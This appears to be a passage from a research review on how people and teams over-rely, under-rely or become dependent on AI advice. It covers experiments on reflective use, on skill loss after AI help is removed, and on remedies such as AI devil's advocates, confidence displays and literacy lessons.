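People's own accounts are least reliable about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that software developers felt faster with AI when they were actually working more slowly. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that advanced AI tools can slow skilled developers. METR studied individuals using the tools of that time, and AI has since become much better at programming, so the finding is not a guide to how fast developers work now. But it shows how enthusiasm can survive poor results,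 because developers who don't notice that a tool is slowing them down have no reason to become disillusioned with it.

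## What distinguishes reflective from uncritical use

Researchers can't tell from a proposal made up mostly of AI-written sentences, like many of those at Procter & Gamble, whether people weighed every sentence or pasted in whatever sounded good. To distinguish reflective from uncritical use, they have to look at what people did before, during and after consulting the AI.

### The parts of reflective use

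Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, describe four parts of reflective use:

- Purpose and awareness: before using AI, people ask whether it suits the task, what is at stake and what they want from it.
- Critical engagement: while using it, they slow down, question the content of its answers and consider how it may be influencing their own judgement.
- Revised judgement: afterwards, they review what worked and decide what to do differently next time.
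- Reflective knowledge: over time, they learn where AI is useful, where it tends to fail and which colleague to ask when in doubt.

Teams that use AI reflectively use what they learn about it to use it better. A team that catches an AI inventing a reference, for example, will know to look up the references first next time.

Schulz and Speck based this account on interviews with three experts and a discussion with four more. They plan to develop a measure of reflective use. Experts can describe what careful use should look like, but an experiment is needed to show whether people who work that way accept wrong advice less often.

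Such an experiment would need a narrower definition of reflective use. Schulz and Speck's "critical engagement" includes relying on the AI neither too much nor too little. If reflective use includes this too, reflective users rely on AI appropriately by definition, and an experiment can't test whether they do. Researchers could instead define reflective use by actions, such as writing down an answer before seeing the AI's or opening the source it cites, and count mistakes separately.

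Managers should also observe how people use AI where they can, instead of relying on people's memories. Another possible sign of reflective use is being able to explain the finished work. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, a study of students' accounts of working with AI, students who set goals, evaluated the AI's output and revised it in their own voice could also explain the result. A manager can test for this by asking an employee to explain a report without looking at it.

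### One suggestion, two teams

Suppose two online shops each sell clothes and books and use two couriers, A and B. Each courier delivers 2,000 parcels a month. Customers return 8% of A's parcels and 5% of B's. At each shop, a team of four gives these figures to an AI, which suggests sending everything with B to reduce returns. B charges 50p more per parcel.

| Step | Uncritical team | Reflective team |
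|---|---|---|
| Before asking | Pastes in the figures and asks what to do | Agrees that it wants to know why customers return things, and each member writes down a guess |
| Reading the answer | Finds it plausible because 8% is more than 5% | Asks whether both couriers carry the same kinds of goods |
| Checking | Does none | Counts returns of clothes and books separately |
| Deciding | Sends everything with B | Keeps both couriers and improves the size guide for clothes |
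| Afterwards | Doesn't look at the figures again | Checks whether returns of clothes have fallen |
| Knowledge gained | None | The AI may compare totals without asking what is in them |

The reflective team finds that customers return 10% of clothes and 2% of books, whichever courier delivers them. Courier A carries 1,500 parcels of clothes and 500 of books, so it has 150 + 10 = 160 returns, or 8%. Courier B carries 750 parcels of clothes and 1,250 of books, so it has 75 + 25 = 100 returns, or 5%. The choice of courier does not affect whether customers return a parcel, so the extra £1,000 a month that the uncritical team is paying does not reduce returns.

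The AI's percentages were correct, so members needed to check whether the figures supported the recommendation rather than whether the arithmetic was right. A member who had guessed that badly fitting clothes were the problem was more likely to do this.

The second team was reflective because of the steps it took, not because it rejected the suggestion. The same steps would have led it to accept the suggestion if customers had returned clothes twice as often when A delivered them. Researchers who counted only accepted suggestions would therefore misjudge some teams.

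### What people can do once the AI is gone

In the example, the AI gives bad advice. In most experiments on different ways of using AI, people got correct help and were then tested without it, so these experiments are better evidence about dependence than about over-reliance.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. The session lasted about 15 minutes. Participants could skip problems, and since there was no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers treated skipping as giving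 up.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without it throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more people who were bad at fractions probably stayed in that group.

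The second experiment used a short test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

These experiments test for dependence more directly than the long studies of hospital staff and students did. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the AI:

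| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly took direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The harm seems limited to people who took direct answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not necessarily show cause and effect.

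The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI illustrate the difficulty. They solved the problems by themselves, as did the group without AI, yet they got 89% of the final problems right, compared with 77% for that group. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. If such people tended to avoid the AI, those who took its answers may have been less motivated and might have given up sooner even without it. All the groups did about equally well on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and might not have revealed such differences.

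Random assignment shows that access to the AI lowered the average by about 6 percentage points. If all of that loss fell on the 61% who mainly took direct answers, they lost about 10 points on average (6 ÷ 0.61). This is close to the 12 points by which they trailed the group without AI, but the calculation assumes that hints did no harm, which also needs testing.

Missed practice may explain some of the loss. People without AI had just worked through 11 problems, while people who copied answers had practised much less. Those who copied may have failed to improve rather than lost existing skill. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts for months or wears off within an hour.

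A school trial offers stronger evidence that the kind of help matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Access raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Liu and colleagues add that a version designed to tutor students partly avoided this harm. The researchers assigned the versions, so more motivated students could not choose the tutor.

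### Thinking aloud to the AI

What people type to an AI can show whether they are still thinking for themselves. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using two board games, Connect Four and Othello. Participants first played from a set position with an AI that knew the best move and would reveal it on request. They then played alone from similar positions.

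Some players explained their reasoning to the AI, for example by saying which move they were considering and how the opponent might block it. Others just asked where to go next. In Othello, the 111 players with AI showed a clear trade-off:

| What players did more often | Correlation with score while using AI | Correlation with later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explained their own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |
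| Asked for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for the solution tended to do better in the first game but worse later. A manager who judged players by the first game would therefore have rewarded a habit associated with learning less.

Players can ask for a move and still think about it themselves. In Connect Four, the more successful players also asked for solutions, but they gave their own reasoning in 8.6% of those requests, compared with 1.4% for the less successful players.

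Li and colleagues did not tell anyone how to talk to the AI, so these findings are only correlations. Players' initial skill, as far as the researchers could measure it, did not explain the link between thinking aloud and later success. A general interest in the game might explain it, since someone who enjoys working out moves will probably talk about them and also play better alone.

The Othello results are less alarming than those for fractions. On average, players who had used AI did about as well in the later games as 100 people who had never had it, though they rated their own success more highly. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages did slightly better than people without AI, by 1.8 discs on a 64-square board.

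The wording of a message also affected the AI's reply. The AI gave more direct answers when the researchers rewrote real messages as direct requests for the next move, and it described the position more often when they rewrote messages as questions about the previous move. Designers can build in prompts to reflect, but users can also change their questions to get replies that give them more to think about.

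### Copying on instruction

People in the fraction and board game experiments chose how to use the AI. In a study of about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, the researchers told the participants how to use it. Yidan Yin and three colleagues published the study in *Scientific Reports*, and Tkacik (2026) describes it for Penn State University in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*.

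Participants did a writing task typical of their job. The researchers assigned them to write without AI, to work out their ideas with it, or to copy and paste its answer. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI.

After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who had written it themselves. They also had nearly 10% less confidence in their ability to do such tasks without AI and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had worked out their ideas with the AI gave about the same ratings as those who had written alone. These results are better evidence of cause and effect than Liu and colleagues' comparison between answers and hints, because these participants did not choose how to use the AI.

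However, being told to copy could itself have caused some of the difference. An employee who chooses to paste in a routine paragraph may feel fine about it, while one whose boss orders her to paste in a whole report may well feel useless. The study also measured feelings, and people can write well without feeling much ownership of the text.

At first, copying raised enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. But when everyone later wrote without AI, people who had copied were 21% less satisfied with their work than people who had written without AI both times. This looks a little like enthusiasm followed by disillusionment, except that they were disappointed with their own writing, not the AI.

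Confidence and meaning were still lower after the second task. The university's account presents this as a sign that the damage is hard to undo, but the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the ratings might have recovered by the next day.

### Groups that reason before they ask

A group can make its thinking visible before it consults an AI. Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, tried this in two engineering courses at Qatar University. Over two 50-minute classes, students worked through a fixed sequence:

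1. Each student thought about the topic alone, and pairs wrote down questions about it.
2. Groups of four or five sorted the questions and picked the most interesting ones.
3. They asked an AI to summarise several perspectives on one of them.
4. They drew a diagram that went from technical facts to ethical consequences.
5. They asked the AI what the diagram had left out, and judged whether its suggestions were any good.
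6. Each student wrote about how the group's thinking had changed.

The sequence covers most of what Schulz and Speck describe. The group already has its own questions and diagram, so it can compare the AI's answers with them. One student noticed that ChatGPT's examples of internet shutdowns included Iran and Turkmenistan but left out those in Gaza. Another student, a good example of revised judgement, had changed habits earlier in the course after relying too much on AI for assignments before the midterm exam.

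In Qadir and Khan's survey of 140 students, half preferred group work with AI to the alternatives, and 29% preferred using AI alone. In the same survey, 90% said the timing of AI use affected learning at least sometimes. But every group followed the same sequence, and Qadir and Khan did not measure learning, so the survey can't show that reasoning before using AI works better. In Natali and colleagues' puzzle experiment, groups that reasoned first were slower to accept both correct and wrong advice.

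*The role of generative AI in collaborative problem-solving of authentic challenges* (Law, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied teams that had more freedom. They were student teams building software to address social problems during a four-week hackathon in Hong Kong in 2023. In the first week, they mostly discussed which problem to tackle and what their product should do. They then used AI to brainstorm, explain code and fix errors.

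One team with little programming experience wrote that ChatGPT could misunderstand its questions, so members had to describe the result they wanted in more detail and ask about anything unclear. They also tried to understand the AI's code before adding it to their prototype, but they relied on ChatGPT to explain it. This made their checking less independent, and they might not have noticed if ChatGPT had explained the code incorrectly.

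Law and colleagues found no sign that the teams had left their thinking to the AI. But they analysed only seven of the 17 teams that finished, all of them prizewinners, and relied on what the students wrote. Much of the material came from entries for an extra prize for reflecting well on how the team had worked, and entrants had little reason to mention careless copying.

The winner of that prize shows that a reflective process does not guarantee a good product. The team had eight members, seven of them engineers. It was very well organised but won nothing for its software. Near the end, a mentor told them that a similar product already existed, which they could have found out in the first week if someone had asked.

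### Does a bad start persist?

The hackathon teams had a month to learn how to use AI, while the American university students in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had 30 minutes. In autumn 2023, ChatGPT temporarily replaced the student tutors who usually helped them with science, maths and economics problems. The researchers analysed 315 conversations, each about one quiz question, between ChatGPT and 182 students.

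Over-reliance was a smaller problem than failing to use correct advice successfully. In 46 conversations, students ignored correct and relevant advice and got the question wrong, while they followed wrong advice to a wrong answer in only 13. In another 66, they followed correct advice and still got the question wrong. For instance, ChatGPT correctly told one student to divide heat by temperature to find a change in entropy. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, presumably because the temperature was in degrees Celsius and the formula needs kelvins. Checking whether the formula was right would not have prevented this mistake.

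Reflective users should follow correct advice much more often than wrong advice. Students followed ChatGPT in 62% of the conversations in which its answer was correct and relevant (131 of 212), and in 54% of those in which it was wrong (30 of 56). This difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that the students could tell good advice from bad.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that poor patterns often persisted from one question to the next. In their list of the most common sequences, all eight students who got their first question wrong after consulting ChatGPT also got the second wrong. But so did 18 of the 24 who got their first right, perhaps because the questions were hard. The list also leaves out rarer sequences, which may include students who recovered from a wrong first answer.

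Nearly half the students (87 of 182) used ChatGPT for only one question. About two thirds of them got it wrong, which may have put some of them off, though it is unclear whether they knew their answer was wrong. Others may have preferred to work alone or missed their usual tutors. The study suggests that students don't necessarily become reflective by using AI a second time, but it is weak evidence that a bad start causes later failures.

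### When accepting advice unchecked is reasonable

Reflective use can be impractical because checking everything can take as long as doing the work without AI. When a decision is urgent, there may also be too little time to form a view before consulting the AI.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) found some support for this objection. They gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

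Given 30 minutes, people who began without AI wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than people who had it from the start, but given 10 minutes, they wrote worse essays. Thinking first evidently helps only when people have enough time for it. The participants worked alone, and a team might need longer because its members also have to discuss what they think.

Reflective use does not require checking everything, though. In Schulz and Speck's account, people consider the stakes before they use AI, and a team that does so may decide that some answers aren't worth checking. A rough rule is to check when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

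- Expected saving = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error

Suppose one in 50 of an AI's summaries contains a serious error, a check finds 80% of these errors, and each error that is missed costs £300. A check then saves £4.80 on average. If it takes ten minutes of someone's time at £30 an hour, it costs £5 and is not quite worth doing. If a missed error would cost £3,000, the check saves £48 on average and is clearly worthwhile.

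In the courier example, suppose the reflective team spent an extra 20 minutes on the problem. At the same hourly rate, that would have cost £40 for four people. The wrong decision would have cost £1,000 a month, so the discussion would have been worth it even if only one such suggestion in 20 was wrong.

Accepting advice unchecked is therefore most reasonable when mistakes would do little harm, be easy to reverse or be likely to show up soon anyway. A team can accept an AI's suggestions for the title of an internal newsletter, but it should check the dosage on a medicine label. It can also accept a guess when it has nothing better, as the quiz teams often did.

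The rule depends on knowing roughly how often the AI is wrong, and a team that never checks can't know this. It could estimate the rate by checking a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen summaries contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%, because at that rate a clean sample would occur less than one time in 20. The team would have to sample again when it changes the AI or starts using it for a different kind of work.

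Everyone on the team also needs to know which answers nobody has checked. Otherwise each member may assume that a colleague has checked them, which could be why Nizamani and colleagues' students tested less code in teams. If a team openly agrees not to check something, anyone worried about it can object.

Relying on AI advice can erode skills that people still need, even when the advice is always right. A shop manager may never have to compare couriers without a computer, so it hardly matters if she forgets how. But if a hospital expects its staff to plan radiation treatment by hand when the AI is unavailable, it has to give them time to practise, even if they have never found a mistake in the AI's plans.

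## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance in groups

A team can avoid following wrong AI advice by rejecting all advice, so trials of remedies also need to measure under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes/no recommendations and 80 are right. A team follows 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so it makes 20 mistakes, 8 by rejecting right advice and 12 by accepting wrong advice. After a warning about AI errors, both rates fall by 10 percentage points. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 50%, which prevents 2 mistakes, but under-reliance rises from 10% to 20%, which adds 8. With an AI this accurate, over-reliance has to fall by four percentage points for every point that under-reliance rises to keep the total number of mistakes the same.

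A good remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong instead of making them suspicious of all advice. Many trials have tested remedies only on people working alone, and some measure only over-reliance, not how often people reject correct advice.

### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that a group has to examine it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people did this badly because they struggled to argue for points they didn't believe. Constantly opposing colleagues is also awkward, which is a reason to give the job to an AI.

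Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with 120 groups of two or three people. The task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend, as in the 2023 chatroom experiment, where groups had followed wrong predictions more often than individuals. For each of eight defendants, members first made their own predictions. They then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case and gave final answers, and the majority decided. A separate language model, GPT-3.5, played the devil's advocate in four versions:

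| | Challenged RiskComp's prediction | Challenged the group's initial majority |
|---|---|---|
| Made three short criticisms at the start | 28 groups | 23 groups |
| Joined in the conversation | 28 groups | 17 groups |

Another 24 groups, the controls, had no devil's advocate. Only the version that challenged RiskComp and joined in the conversation made groups significantly more accurate than the controls, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). Since each decision is either right or wrong, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly one extra correct decision for every two groups. The gain could be due to chance, because the researchers compared four versions with the controls and this one only just reached significance.

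None of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. Groups whose devil's advocate joined the conversation followed them slightly less often than groups that got only the opening criticisms, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.063). Each group saw only three or four wrong predictions on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

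One version of the devil's advocate may have reduced under-reliance. Groups that got opening criticisms of RiskComp followed its correct predictions somewhat more often than groups without a devil's advocate (0.200 standard deviations, p = 0.062). General distrust would have had the opposite effect. Perhaps some groups found the objections weak and became more confident that the prediction was right.

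Chiang and colleagues think that challenging RiskComp in conversation helped because groups discussed the cases for longer and more thoroughly. These groups wrote about 198 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. The conversational devil's advocate also asked members to consider the whole profile and back up their assumptions with evidence. In one group, it pointed out that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile.

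Challenging the majority led to shorter discussions than challenging RiskComp, possibly because it lowered members' confidence. When there are only two possible answers, it can also reinforce RiskComp's mistakes. Suppose two of three members correctly predict that a defendant won't reoffend, and RiskComp wrongly predicts that he will. An AI that challenges RiskComp supports the two members, but one that challenges the majority argues for RiskComp's wrong prediction. Challenging the majority should help when RiskComp is right and the majority is wrong, so its overall effect depends on how often each case occurs.

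The devil's advocate objected to RiskComp's right and wrong predictions alike and had no information about the model's weaknesses. The researchers had trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences. In the experiment's pool of cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The gain in accuracy came mainly from those other defendants. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the devil's advocate about the model's training data, which might let it warn a group when a warning is most useful.

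The most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). The constant arguing may have caused friction. Some participants ignored the AI when it kept repeating itself.

### When the doubter is outranked

A team may already have a member who doubts the AI's advice but is afraid to contradict the boss. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) built on the devil's advocate idea to see whether an AI could help such people.

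In one trial, 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Three members of each group played senior staff and had instructions that favoured the safe option. The fourth played a junior, had instructions that favoured a bolder option, and believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus. Each group did one task without AI and the other with an AI that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also secretly send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

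Juniors liked the plain counterarguments, rating their overall experience of the decision at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Juniors who could send secret messages rated the experience at 2.92, lower than without AI. They also felt less safe disagreeing, rating their sense of safety at 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI.

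The seniors found it easy to dismiss the junior's objections when these seemed to come from an AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The junior had to watch them ignore her idea. In the reverse case, a manager passes on an AI's answer as her own, and colleagues may trust it too much.

Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the ratings are imprecise. The AI did not recommend an option and the tasks had no right answer, so the study did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. An AI can evidently make dissent more comfortable without giving it much influence. A team that dismisses objections because they come from an AI would also get little protection from an AI devil's advocate.

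### An AI that recommends nothing

Some of the risk of over-reliance comes from giving a group an answer at all. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that only helped with the discussion, in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. As in Zercher and colleagues' hiring experiment, each member knew facts that the others didn't.

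The AI, which ran on GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or suggest an alternative when the group agreed too quickly, much as the challenging version of Alex Ivy did in the five-week student experiment. It intervened only when it rated this as likely to help. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not work out for itself which candidate was best.

All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without AI and 56.5% of groups with it. The success rate was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, though participants preferred the shared version. Participants with AI reported no more workload than those without it.

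Part of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. But the shared AI also led groups to discuss more of the facts they needed. They mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

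A group that gets no recommendations from an AI can't over-rely on them, but it also loses the benefit of good ones. The trial had no comparison group with an AI that gave advice, so it can't show which effect matters more. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could get used to this kind of help and become worse at organising their own discussions, which would be a form of dependence.

### Answering before seeing the advice

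In the devil's advocate experiment, even members of the control groups had to make a prediction before they saw RiskComp's. This requirement may itself reduce over-reliance. Researchers call it a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Other examples are making users wait for the advice and asking them why it might be wrong.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace these techniques to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis. They describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did. However, people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

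Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that forcing can make automation bias worse and that doctors may tire of repeated alerts.

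Ghosh and colleagues tried the idea with a language model that wrote a plan for a piece of writing and then a draft. Before judging the draft, some of their 214 participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered what would happen if one of its steps were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question brought no further benefit.

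Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a remedy by asking its staff might pick the wrong one. The experiment's research questions did not cover under-reliance, so it is unclear whether people also became more likely to reject good drafts.

He and colleagues examined both over-reliance and under-reliance. Judging each part of a claim separately helped participants cope with misleading AI advice but did not make them more accurate overall. The method could also cause under-reliance when people paid too little attention to the individual steps. The researchers then tried to make some participants more careful by asking them how useful each supporting document was. Performance and reliance got worse, probably because the extra questions were too demanding.

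There is less evidence on groups. Natali and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which some groups agreed on an answer before they saw the AI's, came closest to a test. But every participant had already written down a private answer, so the experiment can't show how groups would have done if no one had been required to answer before seeing the AI's.

### Displayed confidence and questions from the AI

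Other remedies change what people see along with the advice. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of support. Eighteen people tried each kind.

Before they had any support, participants abandoned 94 of 203 correct answers after wrong advice, an over-reliance of 46% by the changed-answer measure. They also kept 281 of 481 wrong answers after correct advice, an under-reliance of 58%. Under-reliance was the larger problem, and general distrust of the advice would have made it worse.

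The method that worked best showed participants how confident the AI was in each suggestion, next to an estimate for themselves. Their accuracy improved significantly, and they became better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Their trust in it did not change significantly.

In another version, the AI asked questions to make people reflect on its suggestion. Participants who got these questions gave lower ratings for trust and comfort than those who got written explanations. It is unclear whether the questions improved reliance, because Chen and colleagues report a significant improvement in one part of the paper and a decline in another. They also say that accuracy improved, although their test found no significant change (p = 0.302).

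Only 18 people received each kind of support, so none of these results is very secure. Everyone also saw the same question a third time, so some of the improvement when confidence was displayed could have come from extra time to think.

Displayed confidence can help only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the AI from the first example, which was right 80 times out of 100, shows high confidence in 70 recommendations, of which 68 are right, and low confidence in the other 30, of which 12 are right. A team that follows only the confident ones will accept 2 wrong recommendations and reject 12 right ones, making 14 mistakes instead of the 20 it would make by following them all. But if the AI's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, about 56 of the 70 confident recommendations would be right. The team would then accept 14 wrong recommendations and reject 24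 right ones, making 38 mistakes.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that less precise signals, such as "I'm not sure, but...", can also make people less likely to accept wrong answers, depending on the exact wording. It cites further evidence that showing sources encourages people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, while explanations increased trust in both.

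Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other ways of presenting advice from a language model. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with the advice. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer that they should check it, some saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted, and others got hints without a direct answer.

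These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Hints helped people keep their own correct answers, but people took much longer to process them. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice.

### Lessons, warnings and rewards

A company might prefer to teach its staff about AI once instead of adding questions to every task. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles,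 and four of those answers were wrong.

| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Under-reliance | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the increase in under-reliance was significant. Students without the lesson accepted correct answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points for students who had read it. The lesson seems to have made students worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

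Puppart and Aru doubt that general distrust explains the rise in under-reliance, because it should have reduced over-reliance as well. But with so few students, the results can't rule out an equal fall in over-reliance. The lesson also didn't make students spend longer on their decisions, which may be why they got no better at judging the answers.

Rejecting wrong advice did not help the students much either. They then chose from the four other answers and picked the right one only 22 times out of 69. Guessing would have given about 17 correct answers. A remedy can therefore reduce over-reliance without improving results if people can't solve the problem themselves.

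An experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau also suggests that warnings can backfire. Participants classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the research programme behind the experiment.

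Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both errors. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an AI literacy intervention helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task.

It may help to teach people when to be careful rather than telling them to be careful in general. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT about riskier problems but not about minor ones. The trial measured what people intended to do, not whether they later accepted bad advice.

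Paying people to be accurate had a limited effect in an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The researchers deliberately used an AI that was usually wrong. Payment raised the accuracy of people with AI from 9% to 16%, while people without AI were right 27% of the time. Distrusting all of the AI's advice would also have improved accuracy, so the result does not show whether payment helps people recognise good advice.

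### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Tested on | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cost in time or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that challenges the model in conversation (Chiang and colleagues) | Groups | No significant change | No significant change, though accuracy rose | Longer discussions; lower opinion of teammates' information |
| AI that criticises the model's prediction at the start (Chiang and colleagues) | Groups | No significant change | May have fallen | No clear cost |
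| AI that challenges the majority (Chiang and colleagues) | Groups | No significant change | No significant change | No clear cost |
| AI counterarguments in groups with a junior member (Lee and colleagues) | Groups | Not tested | Not tested | None found; juniors were more satisfied |
| AI that passes on a junior's objections (Lee and colleagues) | Groups | Not tested | Not tested | Juniors felt less safe and less satisfied |
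| AI that helps the discussion but gives no advice (Córdova and colleagues) | Groups | Not tested | Not tested | No added workload |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Individuals | Fell | Not tested | No added mental effort |
| Judging each part of a claim (He and colleagues) | Individuals | Fell when advice was misleading | Could rise | Extra steps; further questions were too demanding |
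| Displayed confidence (Chen and colleagues) | Individuals | Fell | Fell | No significant change in trust |
| Questions posed by the AI (Chen and colleagues) | Individuals | Unclear | Unclear | Lower trust |
| Disclaimer, highlighting or hints (Bo and colleagues) | Individuals | Fell | Generally rose | Hints took much longer; people disliked highlighting |
| Short AI literacy lesson (Puppart and Aru) | Individuals | No significant change | Rose | About four minutes of reading |
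| Payment for accuracy (The Next Web) | Individuals | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | The payments themselves |
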